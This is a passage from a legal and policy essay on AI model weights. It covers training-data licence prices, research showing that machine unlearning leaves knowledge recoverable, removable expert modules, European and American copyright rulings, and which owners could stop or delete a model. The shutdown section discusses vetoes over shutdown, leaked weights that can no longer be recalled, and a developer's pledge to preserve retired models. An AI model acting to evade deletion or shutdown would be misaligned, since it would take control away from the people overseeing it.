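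Actual licence prices are much lower in total but higher per word. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 a title to use their books in training for three years, and the author would get half. That price is 33 times what it would cost, by Kandpal and Raffel's method, to have someone write a novel from scratch. Reddit's licence to Google was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 a book, or $1.5 billion in all, to settle claims over books it downloaded from pirate sites. That figure reflects the risk of losing in court, so it is not a market price.

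At HarperCollins's price, D's 30,000 books would be worth $150 million. D's own work would still account for $850 million of the model's value, almost six times the value of the books, so D would easily pass the German test. D would fail only if the price were above $20,000 a book.

Kandpal and Raffel consider the objection that an engineer who reads a blog post about programming and then earns a promotion owes the blogger nothing. They also acknowledge that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train models, and suggest royalties as a way to avoid this. Their estimate ignores quality, so a page of spam counts as much as a page of Morrison. This makes it better evidence of how much work developers have used for free than of what any one author is owed.

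### Taking data out of a trained model

The certain way to remove a book from a model is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation this takes by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one of the models. This made removal 4.63 times faster on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. However, each model learns from less data, which is a serious drawback for language models. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes unlearning as a "partial yet incomplete" answer to the problem of managing models after release.

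Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model. One common method reverses the training rule for the unwanted text, so each step increases the loss on it. Ordinary training continues on other text to preserve the rest of what the model learned. This takes much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to show that it worked, because a model that no longer reproduces a book may still contain it.

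In 2024, researchers introduced several tests of whether a model can be made to forget some of its training data. *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues, trained models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make the models forget some of them. None of the methods it tried brought the models close enough to ones that had never seen those authors to count as effective. *MUSE*, by Shi, Lee and colleagues, tested eight methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most stopped the model from reciting the text. But with seven of the eight, an outsider could still tell from the model's behaviour that something unusual had happened to that data, which is itself a leak of private information.

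Deeb and Roger (2024) used a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten, then asked about the others. The first group of facts gives no help in guessing the second, so correct answers had to come from information still in the weights. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

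Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. The models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That rose to 83% when the researchers rounded every weight to one of 16 levels, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. This is probably because these methods change each weight only slightly. For example, a change from 0.4998 to 0.5003 is lost when both values round to 0.5.

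These experiments used fairly small models, and methods may have improved since. But a developer who claims to have removed a book without retraining should have to provide more evidence than the model's refusal to quote from it.

### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping contributions separate from the start. The best-developed example is FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a kind of model that contains several interchangeable modules and a router that chooses which of them process each token.

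Ai2 first trained a model with seven billion weights on public web text. Each data owner adds a second module to a copy of this model and trains only that module on its own data. The owner sends back the module with a short list of numbers that the router uses to identify text that suits the module, but never hands over the data. The modules work together when Ai2 combines them because every owner trained against the same frozen model. Anyone running the combined model can drop an owner's module, which removes the owner's contribution completely because no other module was trained on its data.

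The researchers imitated seven data owners with collections such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. In a smaller version with the public module and three others, they measured the average score across 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

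FlexOlmo, which keeps the contributions separable, therefore scored 3.7 points, or about 7%, lower than a model trained on all the pooled data with twice as much computation. It scored slightly higher than a pooled model trained with the same amount of computation. (Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in the table give about 30%.) Running a version with three modules also took 2.5 times as much computation as running an ordinary model from the same family.

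Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed anything else. The modules can still leak their training data. Given the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents, a model trained directly on those documents reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7%, and the public model, which had never seen them, reproduced 0.1%. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the numbers each owner sends for the router also reveal the average character of its private data.

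Later work shows that keeping the modules fully separate is hard. *DistMoE* (2026) finds that FlexOlmo's router training falls short of the best routing across subjects. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) tried freezing the shared layers during the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use software tools. A module for tool use scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when they could change. The researchers then averaged the changed layers across all the modules. This improves the model but gives up the guarantee, because the layers everybody uses now contain some of each owner's contribution.

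*EMO* (2026) makes all the words in a document use the same small group of modules during training, so modules form without anyone labelling the data. This tends to sort text by subject, which would help someone who wanted a model without biology but would not help an author withdraw a single biology textbook.

If D had put S's works in a separate module, the dispute would be much smaller. S could not threaten to make D start again, because D could drop the module and lose $20 million of the model's value instead of spending another $160 million. Contributions would also be easier to value. Seven owners' modules can be combined in only 128 ways, and D could test them all without further training, which makes the Shapley calculation practical. As with any deletion, removing the module would affect only the copies that D controls.

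### Wine or grain

An ordinary model, trained on many people's text at once, still resembles wine made from many people's grapes. S may be able to prove that the model contains a heavily memorised novel, but D can't remove the novel with any confidence except by retraining the model without it. For books that left no readable trace, even proving that they made a difference to the model is expensive and uncertain.

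FlexOlmo is closer to Justinian's mixed grain, but easier to sort, because each owner's contribution stays in a separate, identifiable part of the model. Whether fine-tuning can be separated depends on how it is stored. Developers often store it as an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that they apply to the original weights. If the vendor in McCabe's example kept the bank's improvements in an adapter, it could return or delete them when the contract ended. If it merged them into the main weights, it could not easily separate them, as with mixed wine.

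So the developer largely decides which kind of mixture it makes, and the legal rule would influence that decision. If D expected to own the whole model under a rule like section 950, it would have little reason to give up 7% of its performance to keep S's works separate. If it expected to lose a share of the title, or the model itself, it would have good reason to accept the lower performance and keep S's works in a module it could remove.

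## Have courts treated trained models as new things or as stored copies?

Copyright judges have had to decide whether weights contain the works used in training, a question much like the old ones about wine and grain. If the weights count as a copy of S's books, D needs permission each time it copies the file, and so does a hospital that downloads it. If they don't, S can complain only about the copies D made during training, perhaps in a country where such copying is lawful.

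### Photographs in London

In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The model was trained on billions of captioned web images, and Getty said millions of them were its own. By the end of the trial in 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It dropped the claim over training because it couldn't show that any of the training had taken place in Britain, and British copyright doesn't cover copying abroad. It also dropped its claim over the pictures the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

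Getty's remaining copyright argument was about the weights, which people in Britain could download. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which includes an imported article that would have infringed copyright if made in Britain. Getty argued that training the model in Britain would have infringed, so the model was an infringing copy even if it stored none of the photographs.

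The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could be an infringing copy in principle. But she ruled that a copy must contain the work at some point, as in an earlier case where a memory chip in a games console counted as an infringing copy because it briefly held part of a game. Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but in her view the weights had never stored the photographs and contained only the patterns and features the model had learned.

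Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model sometimes produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. The judge disagreed because Stability controlled the training data that caused the model to reproduce the watermarks.

The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Its ruling won't settle every UK question about AI and copyright, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. For example, the court can't decide whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim.

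### Lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London ruling, a regional court in Munich decided a case brought by GEMA, Germany's main music rights society, against OpenAI. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine German songs, using prompts as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos" (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The model gave the lyrics exactly or with slight changes.

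A German court held that song lyrics were physically fixed in OpenAI's model, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though users could read the lyrics only through ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that its model merely strings together the most probable words, so its answers vary, but the judges were not persuaded. They had no list of the training data, but they compared the lyrics with the answers, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that they thought the songs too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

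OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them by computer. The court agreed that the exception covers compiling a training set, but held that it doesn't cover reproducing works in the model during training, because that copying isn't done to prepare for analysis.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in the model and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, which a later hearing will set. Removing the songs from the weights would probably require retraining. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary of the case, the order forbids storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, so OpenAI might comply with that part by running the model elsewhere. It would still have to stop ChatGPT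 from giving the lyrics to German users. An appeal is pending at Munich's higher regional court, according to the summary.

The Munich judges, like Smith, held the developer responsible for what its model produced. They reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the data, trained the model and controlled what it memorised. The judges accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer, but found that asking for a chorus did not count as provocation.

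The same court went further in 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy of the picture or song. They held that Suno had infringed copyright both by memorising songs in the model and by offering the model to the public. They also ruled on the training in the United States, after discussing American fair use law for some 30 pages.

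### Why the two courts disagreed

The London and Munich courts heard different claims. In London, Getty never tried to prove that any particular photograph was in the weights, and argued that this didn't matter. In Munich, GEMA's whole case was that nine particular songs were in the weights, and it could print them out. The Decoder presents the two rulings as opposites and concludes that British law does not recognise weights as infringing copies at all, which is too broad.

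Most of the difference between the two rulings probably comes from the evidence. The Munich judges inferred memorisation from ChatGPT's answers, which they could not have done if those answers had reflected only the general style of German pop songs. Smith would have had much more difficulty finding that Stable Diffusion had never stored a copy if the evidence had included nine photographs that it reproduced almost perfectly on request.

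Some of the difference between the rulings is legal. The Munich judges thought it irrelevant that a model stores text as probabilities, because EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". Smith's description of weights as learned patterns could lead another judge to decide that even a memorised photograph is only a very strong pattern. The courts also applied different rules. Smith had to decide whether an imported article was an infringing copy, after the claim about training was dropped, while the Munich court could ask directly whether OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics.

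Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented Stability, Meta and Anthropic in such cases, but reports having no clients as of July 2026.) Both European rulings are consistent with this test, since GEMA extracted its songs with one-line prompts and Getty extracted nothing it could rely on from the weights.

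Lemley and Cooper consider the result unsatisfying as policy, and it does create problems. A model could be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. It could also become a copy of another book without any change to its weights if someone found a better way to extract the text, as researchers did for *Beloved* with a longer prompt. A hospital that checked its model carefully one year could hold an unlawful copy of a novel the next.

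### The EU's Court of Justice

The Munich court did not refer its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on EU copyright law, because it thought the answers were clear. It noted that a Hungarian case already before the CJEU would deal with them, but that case may settle less than the judges expected.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) says that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and public objections to it, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued Google over Gemini's answers and its training, under a special right that EU law gives press publishers.

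Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He thought the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

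Szpunar sets quite strict limits on that permission. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that a developer may not use plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical barriers. It must also respect owners who have opted out, for instance through robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may collect from a website. Authors can therefore block the use of their work by opting out, but they get no payment if they do nothing. This differs from both the licensing authors usually ask for and the compulsory royalty proposed in India.

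Szpunar's view of the mining exception is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's, but GEMA might win under either. GEMA had reserved its members' rights, and the owners had not consented to the lyrics being on the internet. OpenAI would have to show that the reservation was invalid and that its access to the lyrics was lawful.

In Szpunar's view, a Gemini answer can infringe if the chatbot got past a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The article's facts are free to use. Google would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it failed to take credible precautions. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary, which was partly invented, probably doesn't infringe.

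The judges have begun their deliberations and can reject his advice. If they follow it, they will decline to answer the questions about training and won't have to say whether a trained model is itself a copy. The Munich appeal would then proceed without an answer from Luxembourg. An answer would not bind British courts in any case, since the UK has left the EU.

### Fair use in the United States

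American judges have mostly avoided deciding whether weights contain copies, because a copy can be lawful if it is "fair use". A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the work's market. Judges call a use with a new purpose "transformative", and such a use is more likely to qualify as fair.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, and that the scanning was also fair use, but that keeping the pirated library was not.

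Alsup was willing to assume that Claude had memorised the authors' books and retained compressed copies of them. He still found the training fair, partly because Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users and nobody had shown that an infringing passage reached them. He said it would be a different case if one had. The Munich court, by contrast, treated the copy in the model as itself an infringement.

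Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over the training of Llama. In 2023 he had dismissed their argument that the Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations of their books, calling it nonsensical because nobody could understand a language model as a recasting of a novel. By 2025 there was also evidence that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books, even when an expert tried to make it.

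Llama 3.1 70B had memorised hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff, but a case about the first Harry Potter book and much the same model would have begun with much stronger evidence of memorisation.

Chhabria based his decision on the effect on the market. He thought that training on books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books, but that these authors had offered almost no evidence of this. He criticised Alsup for comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, since a model, unlike a schoolchild, can help millions of people produce novels quickly. His ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

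On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against a developer. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court judgments. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from judgments.

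In her opinion for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions. The trial judge compared the texts and found that the writers had copied 2,243 of the headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could deny it.

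In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, the court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was unfair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The use was unfair even though the finished search engine could only return passages from uncopyrighted judgments and never showed anyone a headnote. Thomson Reuters didn't have to prove that its work was still in the model.

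Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling for misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The criticism has some force, since an editor who must summarise a legal rule accurately, usually in the court's own language, has few ways to do it. The ruling doesn't settle much for D. The court emphasised that Ross's system was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other litigants to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately.

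### How close the rulings come to the old rules

The Munich rulings are the closest to Justinian's test of reversibility, because the judges asked whether someone could get the original back out. But recovering nine songs reverses much less than melting down a whole vessel does, and GEMA got only an injunction and damages, whereas the owner of the bronze got the vessel.

Getty's argument in London was closer to the one in the New York whisky case. Both claimants argued that a wrongful process taints the product, however different the product is from the materials. The New York court accepted this argument when the wrongdoer had acted knowingly. Smith rejected it without having to consider what Stability knew.

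Alsup, like Cooley, was impressed by how far the product had moved from what went into it. But Cooley compared the value of the materials with the value of the work, and American judges deciding fair use now look mainly at purpose and competition. Ross must have put a good deal of its own work into its search engine, which drew on about ten million judgments, and it still lost. Nobody in the Michigan case asked whether Wetherbee's hoops would take customers from the landowners. The Third Circuit's reasoning is closer to the Douyin ruling in Beijing, where the court objected to a company using a rival's investment to compete with it.

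Good faith comes up in nearly all of these cases, usually over where the developer got its copies. Anthropic's books came from pirate sites, and Suno got around YouTube's download restrictions. Szpunar would withhold the mining exception from developers that use plainly illegal sources. But bad faith has a much smaller effect here than it had in New York. Anthropic had to pay for its pirated library but kept the model. The judges also disagree about how much the source matters. Meta used pirate sites too, and Chhabria still found its training fair.

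A developer can't necessarily avoid this by buying data from someone else. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that its contractor's copying counted as its own. Ross's position resembles that of the German meat factory with the stolen bulls, except that the factory owned the meat and only had to pay for the bulls.

### What the rights holders received

None of these courts made an author or publisher part-owner of a model, and none of the claimants had asked for that.

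| Case | What the claimant received | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Getty v. Stability AI | A limited trade mark ruling over watermarks | Remains lawful to distribute in Britain unless Getty's appeal succeeds |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | An injunction over nine songs, information on revenue, and damages still to be set | OpenAI keeps it but may not reproduce the lyrics in it, subject to appeal |
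| Bartz v. Anthropic | A settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book | Anthropic keeps its models and destroys the pirated files |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Nothing for the training | Meta keeps Llama |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | A ruling that Ross infringed, with any damages still to be decided | Ross had closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the case |
| Like Company v. Google | Nothing yet | No order so far |

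The Anthropic settlement is by far the largest payment, but it was for the pirated library. It followed a ruling that the training was lawful, so it is little help in working out what a developer owes for training on books it bought. It covers only about 482,000 books, because a book had to be registered on time with the US Copyright Office to qualify. Many authors must also split the money with their publishers. May (2026), in *What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change*, warns creatives that the terms are less reassuring than the total.

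Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. An American court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion.

D can do the same calculation. At the settlement's rate of $3,000 a book, S would get $22.5 million for 7,500 books, its quarter of the 30,000. That is a little more than twice the licence price. If S had registered every book and a jury found that D had infringed wilfully, the maximum award would be $1.125 billion, more than the whole model is worth.

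An award like that would be as harsh as the old penalty for wilful mixing, but S would be D's creditors, not the owners of its model. To collect, they could try to seize D's assets, including whatever rights D has in the weights. D would probably offer to settle well before that, and S could ask for a share of the model's income as part of the settlement.

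## Who could switch a model off under each ownership rule?

Shutdown authority, the legal right to stop a model from running or to delete it, normally belongs to the owner. But owners have less freedom to destroy their property than people tend to assume, and co-owners have even less. If D settled with S by giving them part of the model's income, D would still decide whether the model ran. If D gave S part ownership instead, D might need S's agreement to turn the model off or to keep it on.

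### An owner's power to destroy

Roman lawyers counted the power to use up or destroy a thing among an owner's basic rights. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought a man could burn down his own house if the fire didn't threaten anybody else's, although doing it in a town was a crime. Honoré included the liberty to destroy in his right to the capital. *Black's*, the standard American law dictionary, defined an owner as someone who could "spoil or destroy" his property until 1999, when a new edition left this out.

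*The Right To Destroy* (Strahilevitz, 2004) finds that American judges had been moving the same way, mainly because they worry about waste. A court will probably stop an executor from tearing down a house even if the dead owner's will ordered it, and a city can refuse to let a landlord demolish a badly burned old building. *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) lists arson laws, zoning and deed restrictions as further obstacles, and says the right to destroy a thing is disfavoured compared with the rights to use or sell it.

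None of these limits obviously covers a file of weights. The closest proposal comes from the law professor Joseph Sax, who would require the owner of an important painting to preserve it, unless the owner is the artist who painted it. Under that approach, if D's model counted as a cultural treasure, D could delete it, but a company that bought it from D could not.

Strahilevitz thinks Sax goes too far, and argues that a right to destroy can protect privacy and encourage people to create things and take risks. This applies quite well to AI, since a developer that could never delete a failed experiment would have a reason not to run it. The worry about waste also assumes that keeping a thing does no harm. D might want to delete a model because it gives good advice on making weapons. Blackstone's concern for the neighbours would then be a reason to let D delete the model.

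Stopping a model is legally much easier than deleting it. On Strahilevitz's definition, an owner destroys a durable thing only by wiping out all of its future value. If D turns off its servers and keeps the file, it has destroyed nothing, and the law rarely forces people to use what they own. If D deletes the file while a usable copy exists elsewhere, it has arguably destroyed nothing either. (D should not delete anything while S are suing, because the weights are evidence and courts punish litigants who destroy evidence.)

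Applied to D's model, ordinary property rules would divide the decision roughly like this:

| Who has title | Who may stop the model | Who may veto stopping it | Who may insist that it stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | D | Nobody | Customers, if their contracts promise it |
| P (75%) and S (25%) | P can refuse to let D run it; deletion takes both | Either, over deletion | Either, for its own use |
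| D, P and S, each free to run a copy | All three together | Each of them | Each of them, for its own copy |
| D, P and S, if running needs everyone's consent | Any one of them, though deletion takes all three | Nobody, except over deletion | Nobody |
| Nobody | Each holder, for its own copy | Nobody | Nobody, though any holder can keep a copy |

### D as the only owner

With sole title, D could switch the model off at any time. A customer with a contract could sue, but a court would be more likely to award damages than to make D keep running the service. Consumer terms usually let the company discontinue a product.

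When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users objected, some because they had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, despite more protests. Users had some influence as customers but no legal right to make OpenAI keep the model available.

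Part ownership might not have helped them much. Very few people own hardware that could run a model of that size, so they needed somebody to keep the file and somebody to pay for running it. A co-owner can perhaps demand a copy of the file, but probably can't make OpenAI spend money on chips.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists several concerns about retiring models, including the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to research and possible risks to the models' own welfare. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes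 interviewing the model about its retirement. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no other AI lab go as far, but he also wanted practical ways to keep some access to the old models.

Anthropic has in effect given up part of an owner's power to destroy a model, but only as a matter of policy. An outsider would struggle to enforce the promise, since no one gave anything in return for it. The promise would also end with the company, which is when the weights would be most at risk. In a bankruptcy the weights would be an asset like any other, and whoever bought them could run, sell or delete them.

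A deployer such as the hospital can protect itself better by contract. It could ask for a long notice period or for escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the model and releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product. Businesses have long used escrow for source code. For a large model, the hospital would also need the money and staff to run the copy.

### Who decides inside the company

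D is a company, so saying that D may stop the model leaves open who inside D decides. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how complicated the answer can be. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. Public shareholders have almost no control.

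Neither the trust nor the founders' share would normally come into a decision to retire a model. Under the corporate law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board runs the company and leaves most decisions to its executives. If the executives refused to stop a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trust's power would be indirect: it could choose directors who would order them to. The founders' share would matter more if Anthropic wanted to sell itself or substantially all of its assets, because Delaware law puts such sales to a shareholder vote. So the founders could block a sale of the company's models, but their share alone wouldn't let them order a deletion. (As executives and directors, some of them could take part in that decision anyway.)

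Directors of an ordinary company might have trouble explaining to shareholders why they had deleted an asset worth $1 billion. Anthropic's directors have better grounds for deleting a model because it is a public benefit corporation, so they must weigh its stated public purpose along with shareholders' profits. Control of the company could also change. The founders lose their control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

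Legal authority inside a company can be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that ordered the shutdown of a popular and profitable model might face similar resistance.

### If only the data owners had title

If a court valued the data so highly that D's own work earned no title, P would own 75% of the model and S 25%, and D would need their permission to run it. But D would still have the file, so if D refused to stop running the model, P and S would need a court order. They have no servers or engineers to run a large model themselves, so they would probably license it back to D.

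Under the German code, P could usually grant that licence by itself, because granting a licence normally counts as ordinary management and P has the majority. S would get a quarter of the fee but could not block the licence. If P did nothing, S could go to court alone to stop D, because any one co-owner may enforce the owners' rights against an outsider. S could no longer stop D if P then gave D a licence.

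The hospital's contract is with D, which would no longer have the right to supply the model. The hospital could claim damages from D, but it has no agreement with P or S and couldn't make them keep the model running.

### Three owners and one off switch

Suppose D owns 80% of the model, P 15% and S 5%. Each has a share in the whole, so D can't delete its 80% and leave the rest intact. At common law, a co-owner of a movable thing generally could not sue another for keeping it to himself, since each was entitled to possess all of it, but could sue if the other destroyed it. The German code leads to the same result, because D would need P and S to join in disposing of the whole model. Strahilevitz defends the right to destroy only for sole owners.

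D therefore could not delete the weights over S's objection, despite its large majority. It could probably suspend its own service as a management decision, but S could still run their own copy or pay a cloud company to run one.

Jointly owned models could follow either the American or the British copyright rule for joint authors. Under the American rule, any one of the three owners could keep the model running, while under the British rule, any one of them could stop it by objecting.

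*The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) describes what happens when many people can each block the use of a resource. In a commons, such as an open pasture, anyone may use the resource and nobody can keep others out, so people overuse it. In an anticommons, the resource goes to waste because too many people have the right to exclude others. Heller's best-known example is Moscow after the fall of communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to lease a shop, occupy it and collect the rent, and anyone who wanted to open a shop needed all of them to agree. Heller adds that reuniting scattered rights can be "brutal and slow".

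Moscow's shops stayed empty because they were already empty when people gained vetoes over their use. A veto keeps things as they are, so who could switch a model off depends on whether consent is needed to shut it down or to keep it running.

Suppose S's 1,000 authors each have a veto over running the model, and each has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to run it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the model would probably stay off even though nearly all of them would agree to run it.

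Now suppose instead that each author can veto a shutdown, and D discovers that the model gives dangerous medical advice. If each author has a 99% chance of agreeing to stop it, the chance that all 1,000 agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000. The odds would be better in practice because authors would talk to one another and read the same news, so their decisions would not be independent. But one author who had died without clear heirs could still hold up the shutdown.

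The default also determines who pays whom. If D needs S's consent to run the model, S can charge for it, as the landowners at Guidacres could. If D needs consent to stop running it, S can charge D for permission to prevent an injury. A veto could also block repairs, since D might need to fine-tune the model heavily to fix its medical advice.

Co-owners could agree on better rules. Because a pause can be reversed and deletion can't, it would be sensible to let D pause the model alone and to require everyone's agreement only for deleting the last copy. It is less clear whether a single author should also be able to order a pause. That power would be useful if the author had found something dangerous, but it would also let any author with a grievance interrupt the hospital's diagnostic tool. Requiring a majority vote within a few days on whether to continue the pause would limit the damage.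 If D had kept S's works in a removable module, S's veto could be limited to that module.

Without an agreement, the remaining option is a forced sale, which gives the buyer sole authority over the model. S could try to buy the model to get rid of it, but at a price of $1 billion they would need $950 million on top of their own share. A competitor of D might have the money and be glad to buy the model and shut it down.

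### When nobody has title

If nobody has title to the weights, each holder may stop its own copy but has no right to stop any other. This is close to the current position in most countries, where D relies on secrecy and contracts. D can stop the model as completely as any owner could while it has the only copy, but not after it releases the weights.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the files and soon reposted them. Owning the weights would not have helped Microsoft much, since it had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable. A property right enforceable against everyone is more useful after a leak, when the developer has given nobody permission. Even then, the developer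 would have to find everyone who had a copy, and some would be in countries whose courts didn't recognise the right.

Open release therefore works like a rule that lets any one co-owner keep the model running, where anyone on the internet could be a co-owner. GPT-4o's admirers would have liked that rule, but it is much less attractive for a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

In the Pluralis scheme for decentralised training, no participant ever has all the weights. If 100 participants each held one part and the model needed every part, any of them could stop it by leaving. If each were offline 10% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 would be online together in only about one of every 38,000 attempts to run the model.

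A practical network would store each part on several machines so that the model kept working when some were offline. With ten holders for every part, and the same 10% chance of being offline, the model would fail only about once in 100 million attempts. But a participant who wanted to stop it for good would have to persuade all nine others who held the same part to leave too. The number of copies therefore determines how many people must agree to a shutdown, as a legal rule on consent would, though the engineers who choose it may be thinking only about reliability.

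The participants could, for example, sign a contract requiring each of them to delete its part if a majority voted to end the project. They could enforce the contract only against participants they could identify and sue, which limits its use in a network that lets strangers join.

### Claude and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) disagreed mainly about how much power a model's maker keeps after it hands over a copy.

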